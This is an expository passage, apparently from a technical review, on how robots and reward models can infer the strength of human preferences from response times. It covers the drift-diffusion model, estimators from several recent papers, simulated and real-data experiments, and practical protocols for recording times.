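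With 25 real participants, CRED's learned rewards for navigation had a median correlation of 0.78 with the intended ones, against 0.57 for the random motions. Participants also rated CRED's questions as easier (a median of 6 out of 7, against 4.5). The random motions didn't have to reach the goal, which made their features more varied but made them harder for people to interpret. This didn't affect the simulated participants, who answered from the features alone. Myers and colleagues expect a similar problem when a robot asks people to compare single movements of an arm with many joints, and suggest showing both options in a simulator.

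A designer can partly correct for this by penalizing difficult questions. Bıyık and colleagues tried a penalty that is lower when two trajectories differ mainly in one feature. In the cup example, the penalty is 0.2 bits lower for A and C than for A and B, which narrows the difference between their scores from 0.28 to 0.08. The penalty doesn't depend on the response model, so it still works when β is wrong, but the designer has to decide how much weight to give it.

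Designers can also check whether people find the questions as easy as the model predicts. They can ask people to rate how easy each question is, as Bıyık and colleagues did, and compare the ratings with the model's predicted uncertainty. They can also repeat some of the questions that the model predicts are easy. If it predicts that a person will choose the same option 95% of the time, their two answers should differ on fewer than one repeat in ten. A much higher rate means the robot has been choosing questions that people find hard.

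## Inferring preference strength from response times

A slider or a confidence rating takes extra effort to fill in, but a robot can time an answer without asking the person for anything more. The time is informative because people decide faster when one option is clearly better. In polls reported in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (Wang and Zaman, 2016), students took about two seconds to choose between the mathematicians Gauss and L'Hôpital, and 89% of them picked Gauss. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between the films *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, and split 59% to 41%.

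To estimate the reward gap from a response time, the robot needs a response model that predicts the answer and the time together. The usual choice is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. *ResponseRank (2025)* relies on this model to justify treating fast answers as strong preferences, but uses only the ranking of the times.

### The drift-diffusion model step by step

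The model describes a decision as noisy evidence that builds up until there is enough of it. For a query with trajectories A and B, it works like this:

1. The person spends a fixed non-decision time taking in the two options and pressing the button. No evidence builds up during this time.
2. The evidence starts at zero. Positive values favour A and negative values favour B.
3. The evidence drifts by u per second on average, where u is the reward gap R(A) − R(B).
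4. Random noise pushes the evidence up and down. Over one second, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.
5. If the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, the person picks A. If it reaches −a first, they pick B. The time this takes is the decision time.

Setting the noise to 1 is a convention that fixes the unit of evidence. It also fixes the unit of reward, because a reward gap of 1 then moves the evidence as far in one second as noise typically does.

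Two formulas summarise what the model predicts:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

mean decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au)

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. When u is zero, the mean decision time is a².

The first formula holds because the average of exp(−2u × evidence) stays at 1 throughout the decision, as the effects of drift and noise cancel out. At the end, the evidence is at +a with probability P(A) and at −a otherwise, so

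P(A) × exp(−2au) + (1 − P(A)) × exp(2au) = 1

and solving for P(A) gives the formula. For the second, write the choice c as 1 for A and −1 for B. The evidence ends at a × c, so its average at the end is a × (mean choice). It also grows by u per second on average, so the same average must equal u × (mean decision time). The mean choice is P(A) − P(B), which works out as tanh(au), and dividing by u gives the mean time.

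With a = 1, the model predicts:

| Reward gap | "A" | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 s |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 s |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 s |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 s |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 0.20 s |

A robot that observes only choices can barely distinguish a gap of 2 from a gap of 3. In 100 answers, it would see about two errors with a gap of 2 and probably none with a gap of 3. But the mean decision time drops by almost a third when the gap grows from 2 to 3.

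### A more cautious person looks more rational

If the robot ignores response times, it uses only the first formula, which is the Boltzmann model with β = 2a. Under the Gumbel derivation, β reflects how precisely a person perceives rewards. In the drift-diffusion model, it also reflects caution, because a person with higher barriers waits for more evidence before answering.

Suppose two people have the same preferences and take in evidence equally well, but one has a = 1 and the other a = 2. At a gap of 0.5, the first picks the better option 73% of the time and takes 0.92 seconds on average, while the second picks it 88% of the time and takes 3.05 seconds. A robot that uses only their choices would estimate that the second person is twice as rational.

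If someone answers the calibration questions at leisure and the real ones in a hurry, their barriers are lower for the real questions, so the β measured during calibration is too high for them. Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. The change would be visible in the response times, because people in a hurry answer faster even on close calls.

### Why times help most when preferences are strong

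As the gap grows, the choice probability flattens out near 100%, but the mean decision time keeps falling, roughly in proportion to 1/u. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, made this comparison precise by working out how much each kind of data reveals about the gap. For a single pair, the information in one choice is a² times the variance of the choice, and the information in a choice with its time equals the mean decision time. The ratio of the two is the number of untimed answers that one timed answer is worth, and it simplifies to

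sinh(2au) / (2au)

where sinh(x) = (exp(x) − exp(−x))/2. At a = 1, a timed answer is worth 1.8 untimed ones at a gap of 1, 6.8 at a gap of 2 and 34 at a gap of 3. At a gap of zero it is worth exactly one, so the time adds nothing.

The cup example has no such large gaps. With a = 2.5, which corresponds to β = 5, a timed answer about A and B is worth 1.1 untimed answers from the balanced person and 2.0 from the careful one. The benefit is therefore modest for a robot that asks mostly about close trade-offs.

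The time also can't show which option is better. In this model, the choice and the time are independent for any given pair, so wrong answers take as long on average as right ones. The joint likelihood of a choice c and a decision time t is proportional to

exp(acu − u²t/2)

If the robot is deciding between "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1", u² is the same under both hypotheses, and the time cancels out. It helps only to tell gaps of different sizes apart. Suppose the robot thinks the hasty, balanced and careful person equally likely, assumes a = 2.5, and hears "B" when it asks about A and B:

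| Answer | Hasty | Balanced | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B", time ignored | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| "B" after 2 seconds | 9% | 35% | 56% |
| "B" after 12 seconds | 10% | 52% | 38% |

A fast answer makes it more likely that the person is the careful one, for whom B is better by 0.44, while a slow answer points to the balanced person, for whom the gap between the options is only 0.18. The probabilities shift only slightly because individual response times are so noisy. For two equally good options, the model predicts a mean decision time of 6.25 seconds with a standard deviation of 5.1 seconds.

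### From choices and times to reward weights

The argument behind the second formula gives Li, Zhang and colleagues their estimator. Since a × (mean choice) equals u × (mean decision time),

u/a = (mean choice) / (mean decision time)

Someone who always picks A quickly gets a high ratio. The gap u is the feature difference between the two trajectories multiplied by the reward weights, so the ratio is linear in the weights. The robot asks each question several times, calculates one ratio per question, and fits the weights by ordinary linear regression. A robot that uses only choices needs logistic regression, which has no closed-form solution.

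Suppose the robot asks the balanced person about A and B 20 times. They pick B 14 times and A 6 times, and take 111 seconds in total after subtracting the non-decision time. The ratio is (6 − 14)/111 = −0.072. In 20 questions about A and C, they pick C 15 times and take 104 seconds, so the ratio is −10/104 = −0.096. With s for the weight on speed and d for the weight on distance, both divided by a, the feature differences give two equations:

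0.5s − 0.6d = −0.072

−0.3d = −0.096

The solution is d = 0.32 and s = 0.24. The robot can't determine the value of a from these numbers, but it doesn't need to, because (0.24, 0.32) points in the same direction as the balanced person's weights, (0.6, 0.8).

To estimate the scale as well, the robot can combine this result with logistic regression on the same choices, as Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. The regression estimates 2a times the weights, here about (2.7, 3.7), and the ratios estimate the weights divided by a. Comparing the lengths of the two vectors gives a ≈ 2.4 and weights of about (0.57, 0.76). If the unit of noise is fixed, adding response times lets the robot separate β from the scale of the reward, which it can't do from choices alone.

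Li, Zhang and colleagues average the answers and the decision times separately, then divide the first average by the second. Dividing each answer by its own decision time before averaging would give very fast answers too much influence and, at a = 1, overestimate small gaps by 83%. However, averaging first requires asking the same question repeatedly, and a person who remembers their first answer will repeat it quickly, which the robot would mistake for a strong preference.

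### Tests on simulated and fitted people

Li, Zhang and colleagues first tested the estimator on artificial problems with ten options and five features. They varied the barrier and preference strength. For each combination, they created 100 random problems and simulated each one 100 times. After 50 queries, the learner had to identify the best option.

The learner that used only choices at first made fewer mistakes as preferences grew stronger, because the best option stood out more. As preferences grew stronger still, it made more mistakes, because nearly every answer was predictable. Asking mainly about pairs with weak preferences helped only up to a point, even though the researchers gave this version the true weights to find such pairs. The learner that also used response times did better than both, especially when preferences were strong. When preferences were weak, response times added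 little but did no harm.

The researchers give two reasons why a real system can't ask only about weak preferences: these questions take longer to answer, and the system doesn't know in advance which pairs they involve. The first reason is less convincing, because the extra information makes up for the extra time. At a = 1, a question with no gap takes about twice as long as one with a gap of 2, but the choice reveals 14 times as much about the gap.

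The next test used three sets of data from people who chose food:

| Task | People | Mean barrier | Mean non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between gambles over two foods | 42 | 1.44 | 0.75 s |
| Accept or reject a snack against a fixed one | 31 | 1.10 | 0.37 s |
| Choose between two snacks | 39 | 1.34 | 0.64 s |

Li, Zhang and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person and used these models to simulate new answers and response times. The learner had a fixed amount of the person's time, between 50 and 300 seconds in the accept-or-reject task, and in stages dropped the options that looked worst until one was left. On all three datasets, it chose the wrong option less often when it used response times than when it didn't. Two older ways of estimating gaps, one of which also uses response times, did not perform as consistently.

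This test took realistic parameters from human data, but the model generated every answer the learner saw. The result shows that response times help the learner when people decide as the model describes and have barriers and preferences like those of real snack choosers. No one in the three datasets judged robot trajectories. Among the 42 people in the first task, the fitted barriers ranged from 0.72 to 2.47, which corresponds to β between 1.4 and 4.9 for the same kind of question.

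Li, Zhang and colleagues normally gave the learner each person's non-decision time to subtract from the response time. When they used the full response times instead, the results hardly changed. This suggests that the subtraction matters little for snack choices, where non-decision time averages well under a second, but the same may not be true for robots. At a = 1, gaps of 1 and 3 should give ratios of 1 and 3. If the robot fails to subtract half a second, it calculates 0.60 and 1.20, so the larger gap looks only twice as large. If it fails to subtract ten seconds of watching two arm motions, it calculates 0.071 and 0.096, so the larger gap looks only about 1.4 times as large.

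The order of the gaps stays the same in all these cases, which helps explain why the snack results held up. In the accept-or-reject task, every snack had its own weight and was compared with the same alternative, so finding the best one required only the right order. A robot that fits a few weights to many different pairs also needs the gaps to be in the right proportions. It should start timing when the person has seen enough to decide, but that moment is hard to identify with videos.

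### Learning without repeated questions

A robot with 30 questions can't afford to ask each of them 20 times. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, removed the need for repeats by predicting the mean decision time for each pair from its features. With a = 1, an obvious approach is to choose the reward gaps r that minimise

(c − r × t̂)²

summed over all answers, where t̂ is the predicted mean time. The trouble is that any error in t̂ goes straight into the reward. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use an orthogonal loss, which adds a correction:

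(c − (t − t̂) × r̂ − r × t̂)²

Here t is the time the person took and r̂ is a rough first estimate of the gap, for example from logistic regression on the choices. "Orthogonal" means that small errors in the first estimates, r̂ and t̂, have no first-order effect on the final estimate. If both are off by a few per cent, they add an error of only a small fraction of a per cent.

Suppose the true gap is 3 and the rough estimate is 2. The model then predicts a mean time of 0.48 seconds, but the person takes 0.33 seconds on average. The uncorrected loss gives a gap of 2.06, barely better than the rough estimate. The orthogonal loss, whose correction term accounts for the person being faster than predicted, gives 2.69. Repeating the procedure with 2.69 as the rough estimate gives 2.97.

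For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues proved that with response times, the variance of the learned weights grows only linearly with the size of the true weights, rather than exponentially as it does with choices alone. In large samples, the variance is never higher than with choices alone. The guarantee assumes that people follow the drift-diffusion model and that the first estimates improve quickly enough as data accumulate. It depends on the total number of answers, unlike the guarantee of Li, Zhang and colleagues, which requires ever more repeats of every question.

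They also state that a wrong non-decision time has only a second-order effect on the result. This is true of errors in the predicted mean t̂, but a wrong non-decision time also shifts every measured t, and the loss doesn't correct for that shift. With a true gap of 3, leaving 0.1 seconds of non-decision time in the data lowers the estimate to about 2.3, even with unlimited answers.

The largest experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images that AI models generated from text prompts. The people were again simulated. An existing scoring program, PickScore, supplied the true rewards, and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the response times. A network trained with the orthogonal loss learned the rewards more accurately than one trained on choices, and it lost less reward when choosing between new images.

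A smaller simulation with 2,000 questions and an unknown barrier shows where the improvement lies:

| Barrier | Measure | Choices only | Times, uncorrected loss | Times, orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Squared error of the reward | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | Regret | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 2.5 | Squared error of the reward | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| 2.5 | Regret | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

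At the higher barrier, the orthogonal loss halves the error in the estimated reward compared with learning from choices alone, but it lowers regret by only 18%. The correction makes hardly any difference to regret. As with the slider, the extra information improves the robot's estimates much more than its decisions.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan found a simpler loss that doesn't need any first estimates. For each answer, it is

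t × g²/2 − c × g

where g is the robot's estimate of u/a for that pair. For a single answer, the lowest point is at g = c/t. Averaged over many answers, it is at the mean choice divided by the mean time, which is the ratio that Li, Zhang and colleagues use. Minimising this loss is the same as fitting c/t by least squares with each answer weighted by its decision time. The weights cancel the excessive influence of very fast answers, so the robot can use single answers to many different questions.

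If people follow the drift-diffusion model exactly, this quadratic loss gives the maximum-likelihood estimate. Comparing the variance formulas in the two 2025 papers shows that, for linear rewards and large samples, this estimate is at least as precise as the one from the orthogonal loss. Echenique and colleagues also proved that the expected squared error in the gaps shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers, even if some feature hardly varies between the options. For a robot with a handful of weights, the quadratic loss is the better starting point, but the robot should cap long response times because one long pause could outweigh many ordinary answers.

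The same loss works for any model in which the ratio of mean choice to mean time has a known form. One example is a drift-diffusion model in which the evidence starts at a random point between the barriers, averaging zero. Psychologists use it because errors are often faster than correct answers in hard tasks, which the basic model can't explain. A random start makes the full likelihood intractable, but the ratio is still u/a, because a starting point that averages zero doesn't change the average distance the evidence travels. Another example is a race model, where each option collects its own evidence and the first to reach a threshold wins. Race models can handle more than two options, but the loss then has several local minima and is harder to minimise.

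Unlike the simulations, Echenique and colleagues' test used real people's choices and response times. Each of 100 participants had chosen about 141 times between some money now and ten dollars later. The researchers trained a separate model for each person on the first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The model with response times got 6.3% of these predictions wrong, compared with 7.5% for the model without them and 12.2% for a race model that also used response times. Adding response times to the model prevented about half an error per person over 40 predictions. This improvement is small, but with 100 choices per person, the model without response times already had plenty of data.

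Two results suggest that the model didn't fit these people perfectly. First, about 95% of the measured times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, compared with about 70% to 83% expected in data that follow the drift-diffusion model. People's times therefore varied less than predicted, perhaps because the researchers' model has no non-decision time. Second, adding the times made almost 90% of participants look more patient than their choices alone did. If the model were right, the times should make the estimates more precise without moving nearly all of them in the same direction.

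### Pooled answers from people who disagree

All these estimators assume that the answers come from one person, or from people who want the same thing. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They aim to estimate the average preference of a group in which each anonymous person may answer only once.

Suppose a = 1, half the group prefers A by 3 and the other half prefers B by 1. On average, the group prefers A by 1. But choices barely reflect the extra strength of the first half's preference, so only 56% of the answers are "A", and the Boltzmann model infers a gap of 0.12. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives 0.21, which is also too low.

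The solution is to convert each response time t into a score before averaging. The researchers prove that, for a known barrier a, exactly one smooth function of the time makes the average of choice × score equal to the drift, whatever the drift is. For short times, the score is about a/t − 1/a. Because the average of choice × score equals the drift for each individual, it equals the average drift for any mixture of individuals.

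An unknown barrier can be estimated from the fastest answers, since noise takes some time to carry the evidence to the barrier whatever the person prefers. The method still requires everyone to have the same barrier, and the estimate converges slowly. It also relies on the fastest answers, where an accidental click would distort the estimate most.

In simulations, the error of the choice-only estimate stopped falling however much data the researchers added, while the error of the estimate with response times kept shrinking. The researchers then drew up to 5,000 anonymous answers from the same experiment on money now or later, and compared both estimates with the average of weights fitted separately to each of 98 participants. The alignment was 0.998 with response times and about 0.994 without. Both are so high that adding response times would rarely matter in practice, at least for these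 two features. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling (2026)* uses a similar idea to let a trained model adapt to new types of people from a few examples, and shows that choices alone are not enough for this in general.

### What times reveal without a noise model

Every method so far assumes a particular kind of noise. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018; journal version 2021) asked what an observer can conclude without that assumption. They assumed only that a person perceives the reward gap with some random error, picks the option that looks better, and answers faster when the perceived gap is larger.

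Without response times, an observer can't tell from a person's choices which option they perceive as better on average. Suppose a person picks A in 70% of repeats and B in the rest. If they perceive A as better by 1 whenever they pick it, and B as better by 5 whenever they pick it, then on average they perceive B as better by 0.8. Response times would reveal this, because the person would answer faster when picking B, where the perceived gap is larger.

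The first theorem turns this into a test. If F_A(t) is the share of "A" answers that the person has given by time t, F_B(t) is the same for "B", and p is the overall share of "A", then A is at least as good as B whenever

(1 − p) × F_B(t) ≤ p × F_A(t) for all t

In other words, at every moment, the answers given so far must include at least as many "A"s as "B"s. Data from a drift-diffusion model always pass this test when A is the better option, and so do data from any model with symmetric noise, including Boltzmann and probit. If real answers to a pair clearly fail the test both as stated and with A and B swapped, all of these models are wrong for that pair.

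The second theorem also assumes that the noise is symmetric, which makes it possible to infer preferences between options the person never compared. Suppose they pick C over A with probability p, and the true gap is u. They mistakenly pick A when the perceived gap falls below zero, which happens with probability 1 − p. By symmetry, the perceived gap exceeds 2u with the same probability. These cases produce the fastest "C" answers and make up a share (1 − p)/p of all "C" answers. The response time that separates this share from the slower "C" answers therefore corresponds to a perceived gap of exactly 2u.

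For example, suppose someone picks C over A 80% of the time and C over B 60% of the time, which makes the relevant percentiles the 25th and the 67th. If the 25th percentile of the times for C over A is 3 seconds, and the 67th percentile for C over B is 8 seconds, the preference gap between C and B must be smaller than the gap between C and A, so the person prefers B to A. Comparing the average times of the two pairs would not be valid, because the right percentile depends on how often the person picks C.

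The third theorem also assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every pair. The observer can then calculate the exact probability that the person would pick B over A, again without having asked about that pair.

The last two theorems compare response times across pairs, so they assume that the gap between two options relates to response time in the same way for every pair. That assumption is doubtful for robot trajectories if trade-offs make some comparisons harder than others, since the slower answers about C and B might then reflect only the trade-off between them. The first theorem avoids this problem because it compares answers within one pair. However, it requires the whole distribution of times, which one person's session can't provide. A designer would have to pool the answers of many participants, and could then infer which option is better on average.

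## Testing whether response times help with real people

Suppose a timer starts when the first clip appears and stops when the person presses a button. The recorded time includes watching two motions, perhaps replaying one, reading the button labels, glancing at a phone and deciding, plus a short delay from the device. Only the time spent deciding depends on the reward gap, and it may be the smallest part of the total.

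The cup example shows how much the rest can matter. The robot considers the three people equally likely, uses the drift-diffusion model with a = 2.5 and asks about A and B. The person needs 2 seconds to decide and answers "B":

| Decision time the robot assumes | Hasty | Balanced | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (it uses only the choice) | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 seconds, the true value | 9% | 35% | 56% |
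| 18 seconds, including two 8-second clips | 10% | 62% | 28% |
| 60 seconds, including a phone call | 4% | 94% | 2% |

If the robot doesn't subtract the clips' running time from the response time, it favours the wrong person. A single phone call during an answer makes the robot almost certain of the wrong person, because under the model a very long decision is nearly impossible unless the options are close in value.

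*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* assumes that the non-decision time is the same for every question and that the robot knows it. This is plausible for pictures of snacks, but robot clips differ in length and people replay some of them. In *FARPLS* (2024), a study of a labelling system for robot motions, participants labelled 115 pairs of pick-and-place trajectories in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes, or 47 to 63 seconds per pair, including instructions and loading. The study recorded labelling time without loading, but as a total for evaluating the system. Studies that infer preference strength from the times of single answers about robot trajectories are hard to find, and the evidence from measured times comes from food, money and text.

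### A recording protocol

The clock should start when the person has seen enough to decide. If it starts at the end of the second clip, people with strong preferences will often have decided already, so their response times will reflect only how long it takes to press a button, even though these are the answers for which times should help most. The designer can instead play both motions side by side, start the clock at the first frame in which they visibly differ, and accept answers from then on. In the cup example, however, a difference in speed shows immediately, while a difference in distance shows only when the arm reaches the laptop. Still pictures of the two paths, with the speed marked along them, avoid this problem by showing all the information at once. They suit the drift-diffusion model best, but people may judge a drawing differently from a motion.

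People probably replay clips more often when they are undecided, so a replay may be a sign of a small gap. But if the clock keeps running, replaying a long clip adds more to the response time than replaying a short one. It is better to pause the clock during playback, store the number of replays separately, and check later whether that number predicts anything.

Device delay matters less, because a constant delay doesn't change the order of one person's times, and a tenth of a second is small next to decisions that take several seconds. A network delay that varies from answer to answer is worse, so the participant's own device should record the start and end of each response.

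The drift-diffusion model suggests a cut-off for long pauses of five times the mean decision time for equally good options, which is 31 seconds at a = 2.5. Only about 0.3% of decisions between equally good options take longer, and even fewer do when the options differ more. Beyond the cut-off, the robot should keep the choice and ignore the time. Capping the time at 31 seconds isn't enough, because the robot in the example would still give the balanced person a 79% probability.

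A softer solution resembles the floor on the error rate. The robot assumes that 10% of times have nothing to do with the decision and could fall anywhere within two minutes:

P(choice, time) = P(choice) × (0.9 × model's density of the time + 0.1 × flat density)

With this formula, the 60-second answer leaves the belief at 10%, 40% and 50%, as if the robot had seen only the choice. The belief after a 2-second answer hardly changes. But the formula doesn't help when the measured time includes watching the clips, since 18 seconds is an ordinary decision time for this person.

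The robot should compare response times only within one person, because if it pooled different people's answers, it would mistake caution for weak preferences. Li, Zhang and colleagues fitted barriers to people's choices between food gambles. With those barriers, the least cautious person would take 0.5 seconds on average to decide between two equally good options, and the most cautious would take 6.1 seconds.

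Even one person's response times are comparable only between similar questions. Clips should be about the same length, and pairs that force a trade-off should be grouped separately from pairs that differ in one feature. The stage of the session matters too. People speed up with practice, but later questions may offer closer options, which slow them down, and the two effects can hide each other.

Finally, the designer needs two controls. One is a model trained on the same choices without times. The other is the full method trained on the same choices with times shuffled among answers from the same person and the same group. Shuffling across people would be a weaker test because it would also remove differences in speed between people. If the times were useless, the model trained on real times would have a 1 in 21 chance of predicting held-out choices better than all of 20 models trained on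 different shuffles.

One person's session rarely gives a clear result, so the designer should run a pilot and count the participants for whom response times helped. If they helped 15 of 20 participants, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

### Ranking answers by speed

*ResponseRank*, from December 2025, builds the comparison of like with like into the training. It doesn't need a formula that turns seconds into reward gaps. It assumes only that, within a group of similar answers, faster ones tend to reflect stronger preferences:

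1. Sort the answers into groups, for example by annotator, session or text length.
2. Within each group, rank the answers from fastest to slowest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward so that the gaps between chosen and rejected options match the ranking.

Training uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Boltzmann formula from choices to rankings. Write g₁ for the gap, chosen option minus rejected one, in the faster of two answers, and g₂ for the gap in the slower one. Both include the factor β. The probability of the ranking is

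exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator is exp(0), from the imaginary comparison. Ranking the imaginary comparison last also captures which option the person chose, since a negative gap would rank below it. If a group contains a single answer, the expression reduces to exp(g)/(exp(g) + 1), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. A designer can therefore mix timed and untimed answers, and put any answer with a suspicious time into its own group.

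Suppose someone in the cup example picks B over A and C over B. At β = 5, the choices alone give odds of 1.4 to 1 that the person is balanced rather than careful. If the person picked C over B faster, ranking the response times raises these odds to 4.8 to 1, because a careful person would have chosen C only by mistake and would have had a much stronger preference between A and B. If they picked B over A faster, the odds drop to 1.06 to 1.

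The researchers first tested the method on artificial options with 20 features. Each training set had 50 comparisons, about as many as a patient person might answer for a robot. They simulated the choices and times in several ways, including with the drift-diffusion model. To imitate fast and slow annotators, they multiplied the times in each of five groups by a random factor. Depending on the simulation and the measure, ranking by speed matched the choices-only model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data, or roughly 31 to 42 comparisons instead of 50.

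With drift-diffusion times and all 50 comparisons, the models predicted this share of new choices correctly:

| Training | Groups equally fast | Groups differ in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Times ranked within groups | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| Times ranked across all groups | 76.0% | 69.9% |
| Times shuffled, then ranked within groups | 68.4% | 67.2% |
| Fixed formula from time to gap | 76.3% | 71.4% |

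Ranking within groups gave a small gain of one to two percentage points, or about four points when the simulated times were less noisy. Response times also improved the estimates of gap size. With drift-diffusion times and groups that answered at different speeds, the correlation between true and learned gap sizes rose from 0.50 to 0.56.

Shuffled times did much worse than no times at all, because a random order pushes the learned gaps towards one another in this method. The designer therefore needs the choices-only control. When the groups differed in speed, times ranked across all groups gave 69.9% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for shuffled times, so they clearly carried some information. But using them still lowered accuracy by more than six points compared with ignoring them.

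### Recorded times in MultiPref

The researchers then tested real people's response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot responses. Four people judged each of its 10,461 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on one randomly chosen judgment per pair and repeated the training 30 times with different splits of the data. For response times, they compared judgments two at a time, and only when the same annotator had made both on texts of similar length. They also tried ranking judgments by whether the annotator called the preference clear or slight, and by how far the four annotators agreed.

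RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, gave these average scores:

| How the training ranked the comparisons | Score |
|---|---|
| No ranking, choices only | 52.6 |
| At random | 47.7 |
| By response time | 47.2 |
| By stated strength | 53.2 |
| By agreement between annotators | 55.6 |

The recorded times did no better than random rankings, and both did about five points worse than choices alone. On held-out pairs from MultiPref itself, recorded times scored 72.4%, random rankings 72.2% and choices alone 70.9%. Random rankings helped almost as much as recorded times, so the ranking method seems to have reduced overfitting whatever order it received. Stopping the choices-only training earlier worked better still, at 74.2%.

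Using agreement as the signal raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points, so the method can use a good signal. It also matched the choices-only score with about 30% fewer pairs. However, the agreement score draws on all four judgments of a pair, while the choices-only model used only one. Some of the gain may come from the three extra judgments, and each pair needs four times as many judgments to label. A robot learning one person's preferences can't use this signal. The gain from stated strength, 0.6 points, was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).

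The researchers suspect that the MultiPref procedure obscured the decision times. Besides choosing a response, annotators rated its helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stated how strong their preference was and wrote justifications. The timer covered all of these tasks. Someone with a strong preference may well have more to write, which would lengthen the recorded time.

A new study could test this explanation by recording the moment of the first choice separately from the moment the annotator submits the form. If the explanation is right, only the time to the first choice should work better than shuffled times. Half of the participants could answer only the basic question, to check whether expecting to write a justification changes the decision itself. MultiPref already contains response times and stated preference strengths, so researchers can check without new data whether the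 same annotator called preferences "clear" more often after fast judgments of texts of similar length. If there is no such link in the data, a better training method won't find one.

### Measured times from people who disagree

Two studies from May 2026 report better results with measured times. Both deal with people who want different things.

Echenique and colleagues tested their method for anonymous groups on samples from 13,793 real choices between money now and money later, with measured response times. The tiny improvement in alignment is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the target was the average of weights that the researchers had fitted to each person's choices alone. These weights are larger for more cautious people, so the target counts those people more heavily unless everyone is equally cautious, as the method assumes. Second, the researchers used logistic regression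 for choices alone but linear regression for choices with times. Repeating the linear regression with shuffled times would show how much of the improvement comes from the times, because it would still learn from the choices.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* tests whether a trained model can adapt to a new type of person from a few of their answers. In the simulated test, adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69.4% to 87.5% when it predicted choices by unfamiliar types of people. For familiar types, adding response times slightly lowered its accuracy, from 92.5% to 90.5%.

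The researchers repeated the test with recorded choices and times from the 42 people who had chosen between gambles over two foods. They treated a small group of participants as the new type and trained on the others:

| Example answers from the new group | Without times | With times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

A gain of seven points from 16 examples would be valuable to a robot meeting a new user. It is also better evidence than Li, Zhang and colleagues' test on the same data, in which a fitted model generated all the times. But the two versions again differ in more than their use of times, because the one without times learned to predict choices and the one with times learned to predict the ratio of choice to time. The reported comparison also has no control with shuffled times, which is a serious gap given the MultiPref results. The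 participants chose between foods they had already rated, on a screen that showed everything at once, so their response times reflected little besides the decision.

### When people step in to correct a robot

The closest evidence from an actual robot concerns when people correct it, rather than how long they take to answer a question. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put blocks into matching holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and participants could grab it at any time and guide it. The data include 3,585 of these corrections.

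The researchers trained a model to predict when people would correct the robot, using seven features of the motion, such as how directly the arm was heading for the goal. It predicted corrections better than a model that used only Boltzmann optimality, the usual assumption in this field. They then used the model in reverse to infer the goal from when the person made the correction. Combining this timing with where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed it gave a better estimate of the goal than either source alone, as long as the test left out corrections in the last tenth of the motion.

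With those late corrections included, adding the timing made the estimate worse than using the grab alone. By then the arm was usually close to the goal, so the grab already gave the answer. Timing also added nothing once the estimate included where the person let go. Many participants waited until the end of the motion to step in, so late corrections are too common to ignore.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, November 2026) turned 876 corrections from the same 120 people into preference pairs. Some pairs rank the corrected path above the path the robot had planned. Others come from the time before the correction, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour either got steadily worse until the person stepped in or improved for a while first. A probit response model learns from both kinds. The first kind was most useful for inferring the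 goal, and the second was good for predicting when people would step in. Combining them worked well for both purposes, even for people who weren't in the training data.

These results show that the timing of people's reactions to a moving arm can carry information, but not that a fast answer to a query means a strong preference. People make corrections while the robot is moving, so a late correction may only mean that the robot made its mistake late. The time of a correction also marks when one motion became unacceptable, whereas the time of an answer is supposed to reflect how much the person prefers one finished motion to another. And a person who never corrects the robot leaves no time to record, while a query always ends in an answer.

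### Fast careless answers and slow strong ones

All methods that use response times treat fast answers as a sign of strong preferences. But a bored participant who clicks without looking gives fast answers that don't reflect a preference. The harm these clicks do depends on the method. When a robot divides the mean choice by the mean time, random clicks nearly cancel out because they add almost nothing to either total. A ranking by speed puts every such click at the top, as a very strong preference. Echenique and colleagues' score for a pooled group is even more sensitive. At a = 1, a click after 0.1 seconds counts as a gap of about 9.

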